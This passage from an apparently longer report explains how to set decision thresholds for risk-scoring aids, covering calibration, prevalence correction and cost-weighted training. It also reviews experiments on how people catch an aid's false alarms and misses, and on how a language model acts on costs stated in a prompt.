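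The harm depends on whether the aid overestimates or underestimates risk. An aid that overestimates risk flags low-risk cases and can become worse than flagging nothing, which Hoessly notes is more likely at thresholds above the prevalence. An aid that underestimates risk leaves high-risk cases unflagged and can become worse than flagging everything, which is more likely at thresholds below the prevalence.

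ADNEX underestimated risk, which made a lower threshold better. When a miss counts nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold with the lowest expected cost should be close to 10% if the probabilities are well calibrated, but Van Calster and colleagues found it at 6%. The expected cost there was equivalent to 0.35 false alarms per woman, compared with 0.38 at the 10% threshold (from the counts given earlier, (20 × 9 + 164) ÷ 894). ADNEX still beat both reference strategies at 10%. An aid that passes Hoessly's two checks does no harm compared with the simple alternatives, but a different threshold might still be better.

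Researchers distinguish several levels of calibration. The weakest requires only that the average predicted probability match the prevalence. Moderate calibration is more demanding: among all cases with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, 10% must have the condition. It ensures that, on average over many samples, using the model is no worse than flagging every case or none. Hoessly shows that moderate calibration isn't strictly necessary for this. A model that predicts 80% for patients whose true risk is 90%, and 20% for patients whose true risk is 10%, gets every patient's risk wrong but still puts them all on the correct side of any threshold between 20% and 80%.

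Moderate calibration can also hide harm to particular groups. In another of Hoessly's examples, the threshold is 50%, and a model predicts a risk of 80% for 10 men and 40 women and a risk of 20% for 40 men and 10 women. For men and women combined, the predictions are exactly right. But the men predicted at 80% have a true risk of only 40%, and the women predicted at 20% have a true risk of 60%. As a result, using the model is worse than flagging nobody among men, and worse than flagging everybody among women.

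The remedy is to recalibrate on local cases with known outcomes. The usual method fits a logistic regression with the model's log odds as the only input. It estimates an intercept, which moves all the predictions up or down, and a slope, which spreads them out or pulls them together. It leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, so it can't make a model better at telling cases apart. Van Calster and colleagues consider a plot of predicted against observed risk, with confidence intervals, the key tool for checking the result. Plotting each important group separately would reveal the problem in Hoessly's example.

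A designer can also skip the probabilities and search local data for the score threshold with the lowest total cost. This method only needs scores that rank cases well. But someone has to repeat the search whenever the costs or the prevalence change, and a threshold found in a small sample may partly reflect chance.

### A change in prevalence

The threshold depends only on error costs, so it stays the same when prevalence changes. But the probability that a case has the condition depends on prevalence, so a model trained on data in which half the cases had the condition will give scores that are far too high where only 2% do.

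If nothing else has changed, Bayes' rule supplies the correction, which Autor and colleagues credit to a 2002 paper by Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker. For two classes it amounts to

new odds = old odds × (odds of the condition in the new setting ÷ odds in the training data).

At a prevalence of 50% the odds are 1, and at 2% they are 1 ÷ 49. A score of 90%, or odds of 9, becomes odds of 9 ÷ 49, a probability of 15.5%. A hospital that applied a 20% threshold to the uncorrected scores would flag this case, although its real risk is below the threshold.

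The correction assumes that cases with the condition look the same in both places, and that cases without it do too. This assumption fails for the Danish scans, since the aid's specificity was much lower on them than in its regulatory clearance. Adjusting for prevalence can't fix that, so the hospital would have to recalibrate on its own scans.

### Limited capacity to act

At a cost ratio of 49, the best threshold in the 1,000-case example flags 116 cases. If the staff can review only 65, they should take the 65 with the highest scores. This is the second threshold in the earlier table, which gives 4 misses and 49 false alarms instead of 2 misses and 98 false alarms. The two extra misses count as much as 98 false alarms, but only 49 false alarms are avoided, so the staff shortage causes a net loss equal to 49 false alarms.

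The lowest-scoring case they review has a risk of about 5%, so the organisation is acting as if a miss cost only 19 times as much as a false alarm. As in Philadelphia, the lower ratio reflects staffing rather than values. The error costs justify a threshold of 2% instead of 5%, which is a reason to hire more staff. If staff numbers later rise above what the 2% threshold requires, the spare time should go to other work, because reviewing cases below that threshold costs more than it saves.

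Ranking by probability assumes that acting on a flag does equal good in every case. When acting on a flag helps some people much more than others, scarce places should go to the cases with the highest expected benefit, which may not be those with the highest risk.

### Uncertain costs

In the invented scan-reading example, the staff could narrow the cost ratio only to between 25 and 200, which puts the threshold between 3.8% and 0.5%. The designer can still compare the available settings by adding up the cost of the errors at each one. The table does this for the four thresholds in the 1,000-case example, using the cost of one false alarm as the unit.

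| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Cost at 25 to 1 | Cost at 83 to 1 | Cost at 200 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 8 | 10 | 210 | 674 | 1,610 |
| High | 4 | 49 | 149 | 381 | 849 |
| Middle | 2 | 98 | 148 | 264 | 498 |
| Low | 1 | 176 | 201 | 259 | 376 |

Despite an eightfold disagreement about costs, the choice narrows to the middle and low thresholds. At either end of the range, both have costs within about a third of the lowest. The two upper thresholds can be ruled out because they never clearly have the lowest cost and can cost more than twice as much as the best.

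If the designer must pick one ratio, the right method is to divide the average cost of a miss by the average cost of a false alarm, because expected cost depends on those two averages. Averages of 125 for a miss (after subtracting the cost of a correct flag) and 1.5 for a false alarm give the ratio of 83 in the table. Averaging the highest and lowest ratios instead would give 112.5, which is too high.

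Averaging cost estimates makes sense when people are unsure about the same cost. When people know their own costs but disagree with each other, as women do about breast screening, a calibrated probability lets each patient and her doctor apply their own threshold.

### Whether costs belong in training

All the methods above apply the costs to a finished model, but developers often apply them earlier, by giving some training examples more weight than others. Elkan's theorem for two classes shows how to change the share of negative examples in the training set so that a standard learning program makes the best decisions under unequal costs. If the program normally flags cases with a predicted probability above 50% and the designer wants it to flag those above 1%, each negative example should count 1/99 as much as a positive one. The developer can set that weight directly or resample the data,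 for instance by keeping one in every 99 negative examples. Resampling works with any learning program, but it either discards data or fills the training set with copies.

A weighted model no longer produces probabilities. With a weight of 99 on the condition, a case with a true risk of 1% should score 50%, and a case with a true risk of 10% should score 92%. A doctor who reads that 92% as a probability will greatly overestimate the risk. A developer who trains with weights and also sets the threshold at 1% has counted the error costs twice, and the aid will flag every case with a true risk above about 0.01%. Dividing each class's score by its weight and rescaling undoes the weighting, though the result still needs checking against outcomes.

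In principle, both routes lead to the same decisions. Elkan conjectured that it would make little difference whether costs were included during training or afterwards. Autor and colleagues tested this by using deep neural networks to diagnose chest X-rays and transformers to classify everyday images from the CIFAR collections, a standard benchmark. In each task, they gave one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times the weight of any other.

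They trained each model in two ways. Weighted training included the weights in the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The alternative used the ordinary loss, and the researchers then adjusted the model's predictions with the formula that turns 10% into 92%. They ran each version five times and evaluated both on new images by the weighted loss, which weighted training is designed to minimise. They also scored the final classifications, counting correct answers on the chosen class 99 times as much. The table gives averages over the five runs, and a lower loss or a higher score is better.

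| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Score, weighted training | Score, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
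| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower average loss than weighted training every time. For every class except infiltration, the worst of its five runs beat the best run of weighted training. The final classifications improved less, with the score rising by about 6% for pneumonia and not changing for cardiomegaly or infiltration, because many changes in probability do not move a case across a threshold. For pneumonia, models that ignored the costs both during and after training had a much higher weighted loss than models trained with weights.

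### Choosing and learning

Autor and colleagues explain the result by treating training as two tasks: learning how likely each class is, given the image, and choosing a prediction based on that likelihood. Weighting leads to the right choice of prediction for a given likelihood, but it can weaken the pressure to learn the likelihoods.

A neural network learns through small adjustments that reduce the loss, so it will learn a distinction only if doing so reduces the loss noticeably. On the ordinary loss, an image with a 10% chance of pneumonia should get a prediction of 10%, and an image with a 50% chance should get 50%. A network that can't tell the two apart has a noticeably higher loss. With a weight of 99 on pneumonia cases, the ideal predictions are 92% and 99%, which are so close that confusing the images adds little to the loss. If all the weight is on pneumonia cases, a network can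 reach the minimum loss by predicting pneumonia for every image, without learning to tell any of them apart. Making all the weights larger doesn't help, because developers would then have to reduce the size of each adjustment to match.

The theory doesn't imply that weighted training always does worse. At very low probabilities, the weighted loss rewards learning more strongly than the ordinary loss does, and Autor and colleagues say weighted training might be best where the early stages of learning are very easy.

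Another, more ordinary explanation is that pneumonia made up only 0.3% of the training images, so weighted training gave a few examples enormous influence, which tends to make estimates noisy. Autor and colleagues reject a related statistical argument because it would predict an advantage for unweighted training even without the later adjustment. That objection doesn't seem decisive, since an unadjusted model could have learned the probabilities better and still do badly on a loss that rewards inflated predictions. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, but a designer would do the same under either.

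The evidence covers two applications, familiar network designs and mostly a single cost ratio. The researchers also tried weights inversely proportional to each class's frequency on the X-rays, and applying the weights after training again lowered the loss, by 3.7%. All the tasks had several classes, whereas many decision aids only separate cases with a condition from cases without it. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work on two-class problems did not find that weighted training was strictly worse. They did not test what happens when cases in use differ from the training data.

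Even if the two methods were equally accurate, applying costs after training would be more convenient. One model can serve several hospitals with different cost ratios, and a hospital that revises its ratio has to change only one number. Philadelphia's developers built the ratio into the model and had to rebuild the model several times. Weighted training is still an option for learning algorithms that rank cases well but estimate probabilities poorly, as long as nobody presents the scores as probabilities.

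### Telling a language model the costs

With a general-purpose language model, another way to bring in costs is to state them in the prompt. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether models act on costs stated this way. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease, judging whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and predicting the results of social science experiments.

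Some prompts stated that a miss costs 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as much as a false alarm. Others stated the matching threshold (33.3%, 20%, 10% or 5%), and a third version offered a bet with equivalent odds. Anyone trying only to minimise expected cost would respond identically to all three versions. The researchers also asked each model for its probability in every case. They used all the answers to estimate the probability at which the model became more likely than not to act, and compared this with the threshold in the instructions.

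Of the three models plotted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, came closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by the mid-sized Qwen3 32B and then the small Gemma 3 4B. The weaker models also responded differently to equivalent instructions. They often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the decision as a bet, an effect largely absent in the strongest models.

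The study measured each threshold on the scale of the model's own stated probabilities. A model can therefore apply a 10% threshold as instructed even if the cases it rates at 10% have a real risk of 25%. The study covered only single yes-or-no decisions, with cost ratios up to 19. Medical screening or airport security may call for much higher ratios.

It is safer for a designer to ask the model for a probability and apply the threshold in ordinary software than to state the costs in a prompt. Designers can then check the probability against outcomes, as they would any other score, and the cost ratio has exactly the effect they intended. This approach loses little information with the best models, whose stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder got from combining all of a model's other answers. With weaker models, the stated probability was a much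 poorer guide to how they would act.

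## How people handle an aid's misses and false alarms

The number of errors a person and an aid make together depends on how often the person rejects the aid's false alarms and finds the cases it missed. The aid's errors can also change how the person responds to its later output, even when that output is correct.

### False alarms and reliance

Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance suggests a sensible way to use an imperfect aid. Compliance should depend on how often the flags are right, and reliance on how often unflagged cases are harmless. Someone whose aid raises many false alarms but never misses anything should therefore check every flag and give her full attention to other work when nothing is flagged.

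*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), an early experiment that pointed to the distinction between compliance and reliance, reports that participants did not make the best use of a warning system, whether or not its warnings were valid. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) directly tested whether false alarms affect only compliance.

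Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois tracked a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They pressed a key if the gauge's value left a safe range. Researchers told them to treat the two tasks as equally important. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and the value left the range in half of them. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right and gave a spoken alert when the value left the range. The other two groups each had an aid that made 32 errors in 80 trials.

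| | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | 32 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 32 |
| Correctly silent | 8 | 40 |

Participants knew which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen flashed green or red to show whether they had answered correctly.

The false alarms reduced compliance, as expected. Participants whose aid gave false alarms took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a real failure after an alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for the group with the perfect aid and 0.91 seconds for the group with no aid. They still acted on 93% of the real alerts, so the main effect was a delay while they checked. Misses did not reduce compliance. The group with the miss-prone aid acted on every alert, in 0.37 seconds on average.

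The researchers measured reliance by how well people tracked the target in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alert. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until they heard an alert. But they tracked the target clearly worse than the group with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. Their average tracking error was 243, against 182 with the miss-prone aid, but this difference was not statistically significant.

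False alarms also harmed the final decisions more than misses did. Judging from how often participants agreed with each aid, those using the false-alarm-prone aid gave about 15 wrong answers each, and those using the miss-prone aid gave about 9. The group without an aid told failures from normal readings better than the group with the false-alarm-prone aid did.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of pilots flying a simulated drone. Dixon and colleagues report that when false alarms were frequent in that study, pilots looked more at the instruments the aid was monitoring and less at their other tasks, although the study was too small to be conclusive. Matzen and colleagues cite *Effects of response bias and judgment framing on operator use* (2011) among the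 studies in which misses and false alarms each reduced both compliance and reliance, with false alarms reducing compliance more.

### Why false alarms might reduce reliance

One of Dixon and colleagues' three explanations is that alerts interrupt people. The false-alarm-prone aid gave 72 alerts, the perfect aid 40, and the miss-prone aid 8. But the tracking scores come from the seconds before any alert, so an interruption would have to affect people well into the next trial.

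Another explanation is that people notice false alarms more readily than misses and conclude that the aid is generally unreliable, without asking which of its outputs are wrong. But the difference can't be only in how noticeable the errors are, because the coloured flash in this experiment revealed both kinds. Bartlett and McCarley (2018) also cite evidence that people use aids prone to false alarms less even when the two errors look alike.

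Bartlett and McCarley then tested, in *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, whether people prefer an aid that shares their own leaning towards caution or boldness. Participants screened simulated baggage, and a points system encouraged some to report a target readily and others to hold back. Matching the aid's leaning to the participant's made no difference. People with the miss-prone aid responded faster to bags that contained a target, whichever behaviour the points encouraged.

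The remaining explanation is that people watch the gauge to prepare for the next alert. This would have been reasonable because 90% of trials with the false-alarm-prone aid included an alert, and 44% of those alerts were false. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because preparation should have made these participants respond faster, but they took longer. However, people might look at the gauge in advance and still check it again after the alert, which could slow their response. If preparation is the reason, reliance should recover when alerts become rare, because there would be less to prepare for, whereas it might not recover if the reason is general distrust. With about eight students in each group, the experiment cannot separate these possibilities.

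Other evidence suggests that people fail to judge the parts of an aid's work separately. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 online participants played a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need. They had a simple rule that made them fairly accurate for one crop, but had to work out a rule themselves for the other. They could hand over either prediction to an AI system that outperformed almost all of them on both crops, even in the versions where it made systematic errors on one.

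The system's record on one crop affected how much participants used it for the other, even though that record was irrelevant. When the system was as accurate as possible on the easy crop, participants handed fewer easy-crop predictions over to it if it made systematic errors on the hard crop. But errors on the easy crop could make participants hand over more hard-crop predictions. General distrust would not explain that increase, so people may partly be comparing the system's performance on the two crops.

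Erlei and colleagues also compared frequent small errors with rare large ones, and found moderate evidence that people handed over more of the hard predictions when the errors were small and frequent. They suggest that people lose confidence in their own predictions when perfect ones are extremely rare. Radiologists might therefore abandon an aid after one very large error, though nobody in this experiment was an expert or had to deal with the consequences of an error.

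### Five experiments with simulated errors

Matzen and colleagues studied how people handle individual errors when they have no other task. Participants looked at grey, cloudy images of ten letters and decided whether one of them was a T with its crossbar exactly in the centre. The other letters were similar shapes with the crossbar off centre, which the researchers called Ls. In four of the five experiments, a blue box marked the letter that a machine-learning model had supposedly identified as a T. The researchers had placed the boxes themselves, which let them control the number and type of errors and ensure that the images with errors were not unusually difficult.

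| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Recruited | Analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing (no aid) | 58 | 37 |
| 2 | The aid's accuracy | 216 | 208 |
| 3 | The type of error the aid made | 669 | 587 |
| 4 | Which images the instructions called most important | 347 | 303 |
| 5 | Which of the aid's errors the instructions warned about | 345 | 300 |

Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and received $2 for judging 120 images. Nobody told them whether their answers were right. Many people in Experiment 1 clicked at random, so the researchers limited Experiment 2 to workers with a "master" qualification, which Amazon gives for consistently good work. The later experiments were larger and there were too few masters to fill them, so they were also open to other workers.

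Without an aid, people found about 74% of the Ts and answered correctly on 80% of the images. In Experiment 2, the aid was right on between 50% and 95% of the images. Its errors were split equally between missing a T, boxing an L in an image with no T, and boxing an L when there was a T elsewhere in the image. In the last case, someone who simply accepted the box would give the right answer for the wrong reason. The table therefore compares participants' accuracy with the score they would have got by answering "yes" to every image with a box and "no" to every image without one.

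| Aid's accuracy | Score from copying the aid | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 87% |
| 60% | 73% | 88% |
| 70% | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 93% | 96% |
| 95% | 97% | 97% |

Even an aid that was wrong half the time seems to have helped, since its correct boxes saved people from searching for a T that was hard to see. The 7-point gain over Experiment 1 may be partly because the workers were better. As the aid became more accurate, participants improved less on what they could have achieved by copying it, and at 95% accuracy they added nothing measurable.

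With the 90%-accurate aid, participants rejected 89% of its false alarms but found only 52% of the Ts it had missed. At every level of aid accuracy, they found fewer than 70% of the missed Ts, less than the 74% that people found unaided in Experiment 1. This is more striking because the aided participants were masters, who should have been better at the task than the workers in Experiment 1.

### Checking a flag and searching for a miss

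A false alarm shows people where to check. In these experiments, they only had to check whether the boxed letter's crossbar was centred. When the aid missed a T, no box marked it, so to catch these misses people had to search all ten letters, including in many images that had no T.

The consequences are clear in Experiment 3. For some participants all of the aid's errors were false alarms, and for others all were misses.

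| Aid's accuracy | Participants' accuracy, all errors false alarms | Participants' accuracy, all errors misses | False alarms rejected | Missed targets found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 83% | 78% | 48% |
| 80% | 92% | 86% | 74% | 43% |
| 90% | 93% | 92% | 64% | 37% |

Two aids with the same accuracy can lead to quite different team accuracy. At 70% accuracy, one aid raised 36 false alarms in 120 images and the other missed 36 Ts. Participants accepted about 8 of the false alarms but overlooked about 19 of the missed Ts. At 90%, people still handled misses much worse than false alarms, but each aid made only 12 errors, so team accuracy differed by just one point and would not reveal the problem on its own.

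Response times suggest that people mishandle false alarms and misses in different ways. Participants who wrongly accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not examined the letter. Of roughly 30 people in each group, five accepted all or nearly all of the false alarms from the 70%-accurate aid, and eleven did so with the 90%-accurate aid. When the aid missed a T, people who overlooked it took as long as people who found it, which suggests they had looked and failed to see it. Persuading people to check should therefore help with false alarms, but may help less with misses.

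A flag is easy to check only when the person can see the evidence for it. A radiologist can examine the region that an aid has marked, but a parole board has no similar way to check a forecast that a prisoner will commit a violent crime. The advantage of false alarms over misses in the letter task depends on people being able to see at a glance whether a flag is correct.

### Judging flags by how rare the condition is

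When the evidence on a case is ambiguous, a person can still use the base rate to judge whether a flag is plausible. But people often neglect base rates, and doctors sometimes confuse a test's sensitivity with its positive predictive value.

An aid can worsen this neglect if its training data contained too many examples of a rare condition. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), von Felten, Schöning and colleagues asked 46 people without medical training to decide whether invented patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, based on ten symptoms that don't clearly distinguish the three. Participants gave an answer, saw the aid's advice and answered again. Each person used one aid trained on balanced data and one trained on data with too many dengue cases, as might happen if developers collected the data during an outbreak.

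When people answer both before and after seeing the aid's answer, researchers can tell when it changed their minds. Von Felten and colleagues calculated how often people switched to the aid's answer when their first answer was wrong and the aid's was right, and how often they kept their first answer when it was right and the aid's was wrong. A person who used the aid perfectly would score 100% on both measures. The measures exclude cases where the person and the aid agreed from the start, because those cases show nothing about the aid's influence.

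Participants were worse at judging when to follow the aid trained on too many dengue cases. With the balanced aid, they got better at this over time. The researchers found that base-rate neglect and the aid's bias reinforced each other. Remembering that dengue is far rarer than a cold gives someone a reason to question repeated advice that patients have it. Without that reason, a person who treats all three diseases as equally likely may start suggesting dengue more often herself.

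The study was small, and the researchers added the analysis of changes over time after registering their plans, so that finding is more tentative. Correcting the model's probabilities for the actual prevalence, which the threshold calculations require anyway, is more dependable than hoping users will do it in their heads.

### Rare errors and the mix of errors

People are bad at spotting things that rarely appear, which may include an aid's errors. In Experiment 2 of the letter study, participants rejected nearly all of the aid's false alarms when it was 50% accurate, but significantly fewer when it was 95% accurate. They also found 52% of the Ts that the aid missed when it was 90% accurate, compared with 66% when it was 70% accurate.

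The later experiments support this less clearly. In Experiment 3, when all errors were of one type, the fall in both detection rates between 70% and 90% accuracy was not statistically significant. In Experiment 4, people rejected more false alarms with a 90%-accurate aid than with an 80%-accurate one. A high-accuracy aid gives each participant few errors to respond to, only two of each type at 95%, so the detection rates at high accuracy are uncertain. Matzen and colleagues also point out that participants in the later experiments caught few errors to begin with, which left less room for a decline.

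A more accurate aid can leave fewer errors in the final decisions even if people become less watchful. In Experiment 2, participants overlooked about four of the 12 Ts that the 70%-accurate aid missed, and about two of the four that the 90%-accurate aid missed. But it is risky to assume that people will catch the same share of errors after an upgrade. An organisation that did so here would have expected 1.4 Ts to get past both the aid and the person, instead of 1.9.

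The mix of errors affected how watchful people were. For some groups in Experiment 3, the 90%-accurate aid made both misses and false alarms, in different proportions. Participants rejected 50% of the false alarms when these were a third of the aid's errors, and 89% when they were two thirds. They also found more of the Ts the aid missed (44% instead of 26%), though this second difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Noticing an obvious error may remind people that the aid also makes less obvious ones. People had few such reminders when most errors were misses, and they found fewer missed Ts as the aid became more accurate.

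At the end of Experiment 2, participants estimated the aid's accuracy. Among those whose aid was 50% accurate, people who estimated correctly gave the right answer on 85% of the images the aid got wrong, compared with 67% for those who overestimated it. Some people may have overestimated the aid because they overlooked its errors, so this result doesn't establish that telling people an aid's true accuracy would help them catch its errors.

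### Which instructions helped

In Experiments 4 and 5, Matzen and colleagues reused images and boxes from Experiment 2 and added a final screen of instructions. In Experiment 4, people read which images were most important to get right. In Experiment 5, they also read a warning about the aid's errors. The table gives the share of the aid's missed Ts that people found.

| Added instruction | 70%-accurate aid | 80%-accurate aid | 90%-accurate aid |
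|---|---|---|---|
| All images matter equally (Experiment 4) | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a T matter most (Experiment 4) | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Images without a T matter most (Experiment 4) | 51% | 36% | 38% |
| Watch for any error by the aid (Experiment 5) | 35% | 35% | 41% |
| Watch for false alarms (Experiment 5) | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| Watch for misses (Experiment 5) | 30% | 31% | 32% |

Telling people to watch for misses did not help them find the misses. The most effective instruction was that images without a T mattered most, with no mention of the aid's errors. People seem to have responded by examining the images without a box. They spent longer on the images that had no T and found more of the Ts that the aid had missed. Experiment 5 combined the same emphasis with a warning that the aid might put a box around the wrong letter. This apparently drew attention back to the boxes,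 and people found fewer of the missed Ts.

A general warning to watch for errors also helped. People who received it found more of the Ts the aid had missed and rejected more of its false alarms than people who were only asked to judge every image correctly. The general warning may have worked better than a specific one because it did not direct people towards one part of the task. Matzen and colleagues compare their results with an experiment by Kunar and Watson in which people searched for cancers with a detection aid. Warning people that the aid might cause them to miss a cancer had little effect, but telling them not to use its marks at all improved their answers when the marks were wrong.

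A designer could apply this by giving users a task to do on unflagged cases, such as searching a particular region of the scan, instead of reminding them that the aid is fallible. But fully searching every unflagged case takes up much of the time the aid was supposed to save. Even with the best instruction, people overlooked about half or more of the Ts that the aid missed.

The choice of workers made a larger difference than any of the instructions. The masters in Experiment 2 had found 66%, 67% and 52% of the Ts the aid missed at the same three levels of accuracy, without any added emphasis. Screening for careless workers was also less effective in the later experiments. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 60%, which removed many of the random clickers in Experiment 1, but with an aid that was at least 70% accurate, someone could pass by copying its answers without searching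 the images. The low detection rates in Experiments 3 to 5 therefore probably reflect some workers' lack of effort as well as the difficulty of the task. Radiologists have more skill and more at stake, so they may well do better, but hospitals cannot infer from these results by how much.

### Which error does more damage

The two sets of experiments seem to contradict each other. The students monitoring a gauge went along with 35% of the aid's false alarms but only 5% of its misses. The masters using the 90%-accurate aid in the letter task went along with 11% of its false alarms and 48% of its misses.

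Much of the difference comes from what people had to search. The students had only one gauge, so they knew where to look with or without an alert. When the needle left the safe range, it stayed out for at least 18 seconds or until they responded. Unlike a box around one of ten letters, a false alarm did not narrow their search, and to check it they had to work out the safe range and read an awkward dial.

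The students also had a much better reason than the participants in the letter task to distrust the aid's silence. Their miss-prone aid missed 32 of 40 failures, so when it was silent there was a 44% chance that the gauge had failed. They knew in advance that it would miss failures, and the feedback confirmed it. In the letter task with the 90%-accurate aid, only about 8% of the images without a box contained a T, and nobody told participants when they had overlooked one. With most aids in hospitals and airports, as in the letter task, misses are rare and often go unnoticed, so people are likely to rely on silence more than the students did.

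A miss is usually harder to correct than a false alarm, at least when people have to search for what the aid has left unmarked. But false alarms also affect how people handle other cases. People respond more slowly to real alerts and may stop trusting that no alert means no problem. The students whose aid was prone to false alarms still acted on most real alerts, but 56% of the alerts they heard were real. In the Danish hospital, only 21% of the aid's flags were right, and compliance could fall much further at that rate.

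When false alarms make people rely less on an aid, the effect can be helpful or harmful, depending on what else they have to do. In the letter task, people had no other work, and a higher proportion of false alarms seemed to make them search more carefully and find more of what the aid had missed. In the gauge experiment, the aid never missed a failure, so the extra watching found nothing and made people worse at tracking. A radiologist with time to spare might benefit from trusting unmarked scans less, but on a busy shift the same caution delays the next patient's scan.

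## Setting the threshold for the person and the aid together

When a person reviews an aid's flags, a false alarm may waste only the time she takes to dismiss it, and a correct flag helps only if she acts on it. The best threshold for the aid alone can therefore be wrong for the person and the aid together.

Suppose a miss costs 19 times as much as acting on a false alarm, so an aid working alone should flag every case with a risk above 5%. Now suppose a reviewer checks each flagged case. Each check costs a twentieth as much as acting on a false alarm, and she misjudges 10% of the flagged cases, whether or not they have the condition. If acting on a false alarm costs 1 unit, the expected cost of flagging a case with probability p of having the condition is 0.05 + 0.1 × (1 − p) + 1.9 × p, and the expected cost of not flagging it is 19 × p. Flagging now has the lower expected cost at any risk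 above about 0.9%. If she would find half of the unflagged cases that have the condition anyway during her other work, flagging prevents fewer misses, and the best threshold rises to about 2%.

Designers of alarms for factories, cockpits and control rooms usually chose the threshold that gave the alarm itself the best detection and false-alarm rates. The analysis in *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) shows that this threshold does not give the best results for the operator and the alarm together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can bring large gains.

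### Two decisions in sequence

In the two-stage model, the aid decides first, and the person then adjusts how much evidence of her own she requires. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give formulas for the size of this adjustment. They measure the strength of her evidence by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier that evidence is when the condition is present than when it is absent. Without an aid, and with a cost ratio of R, she should act when the likelihood ratio exceeds

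β = (1 − prevalence) ÷ (prevalence × R).

If the aid flags the case, she should multiply β by the aid's false-alarm rate divided by its sensitivity. If the aid doesn't flag it, she should multiply β by the aid's specificity divided by its miss rate (1 − sensitivity).

With a prevalence of 2% and a cost ratio of 49, β is 1, so an unaided reviewer should act whenever her evidence favours the condition at all. With an aid whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, β falls to 1/9 for flagged cases and rises to 9 for unflagged ones. She should then act on a flagged case unless her own evidence is more than nine to one against the condition, and on an unflagged case only if it is more than nine to one in favour.

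The gap between these two standards depends only on the aid's error rates, so it changes whenever the designer moves the threshold. At a lower threshold, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, the standards would be about 1/5 and 16. A reviewer who kept her old standards would dismiss too few flags and act on too many unflagged cases.

Even when a reviewer adjusts perfectly, the reviewer and the aid together may be only modestly more accurate than the better of the two alone. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible result for people and aids of different skill. Their figures can be converted into the share of cases classified correctly, assuming that the two errors matter equally and half the cases have the condition. A person and an aid who are each right 69% of the time can reach about 74% together. Adding the same person to an aid that is right 84% of the time raises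 accuracy by less than one percentage point.

Real pairs of a person and an aid often do worse. In the experiments that Meyer and Kuchar review, when the aid was good, people shifted their standards in the right direction but not far enough. People also responded to warnings that were unrelated to the state of the system. A pair can do worse than the aid alone if the person underuses a good aid, or worse than the person alone if the person overuses a poor one.

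The calculation also assumes that the person's information is independent of the aid's, given the true state of the case. A radiologist and an aid looking at the same scan will often make errors on the same cases, which reduces the possible gain further. However, the calculation leaves out the effort an aid can save. Many organisations buy an aid so that staff don't have to review unflagged cases, and for them it can be worth having even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

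### When more flags find fewer cases

If nobody examines unflagged cases, the number of positive cases found depends on the aid's sensitivity and on compliance, which here means properly checking a flagged case. The following invented example uses two thresholds for the same model and 1,000 cases, 2% of them positive.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
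| Specificity | 80% | 95% |
| Correct flags | 19 | 16 |
| False alarms | 196 | 49 |
| Flags that are right | 8.8% | 24.6% |
| Cases found at 90% compliance | 17.1 | 14.4 |
| Cases found at 70% compliance | 13.3 | 11.2 |

At equal compliance, the low threshold always finds more cases. But it produces 215 flags instead of 65, and fewer than one in eleven is correct. If this reduces compliance to 70% while compliance at the high threshold stays at 90%, the low threshold finds 13.3 cases and the high threshold finds 14.4. The two would find the same number if compliance at the low threshold were about 76% (14.4 ÷ 19).

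That comparison counts only the cases found, but users also check more false alarms at the low threshold. If a miss costs 100 times as much as checking a false alarm, compliance at the low threshold must be about 82% for it to be as good as the high one.

Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment gives a reason to expect some fall. It doesn't show how large the fall would be, because more than half of the alerts in that experiment were right, a higher share than even the high threshold gives here.

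### Whether the most accurate model is the best teammate

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, ask whether a team should always use the most accurate model available. In their setup, a person sees the model's answer and its confidence, and then either accepts the answer or works the case out herself. A correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses β points (a penalty here, unrelated to the β above). Solving the case herself costs λ points of effort, and she is then right with probability a. She does best to accept when the model's confidence is at least

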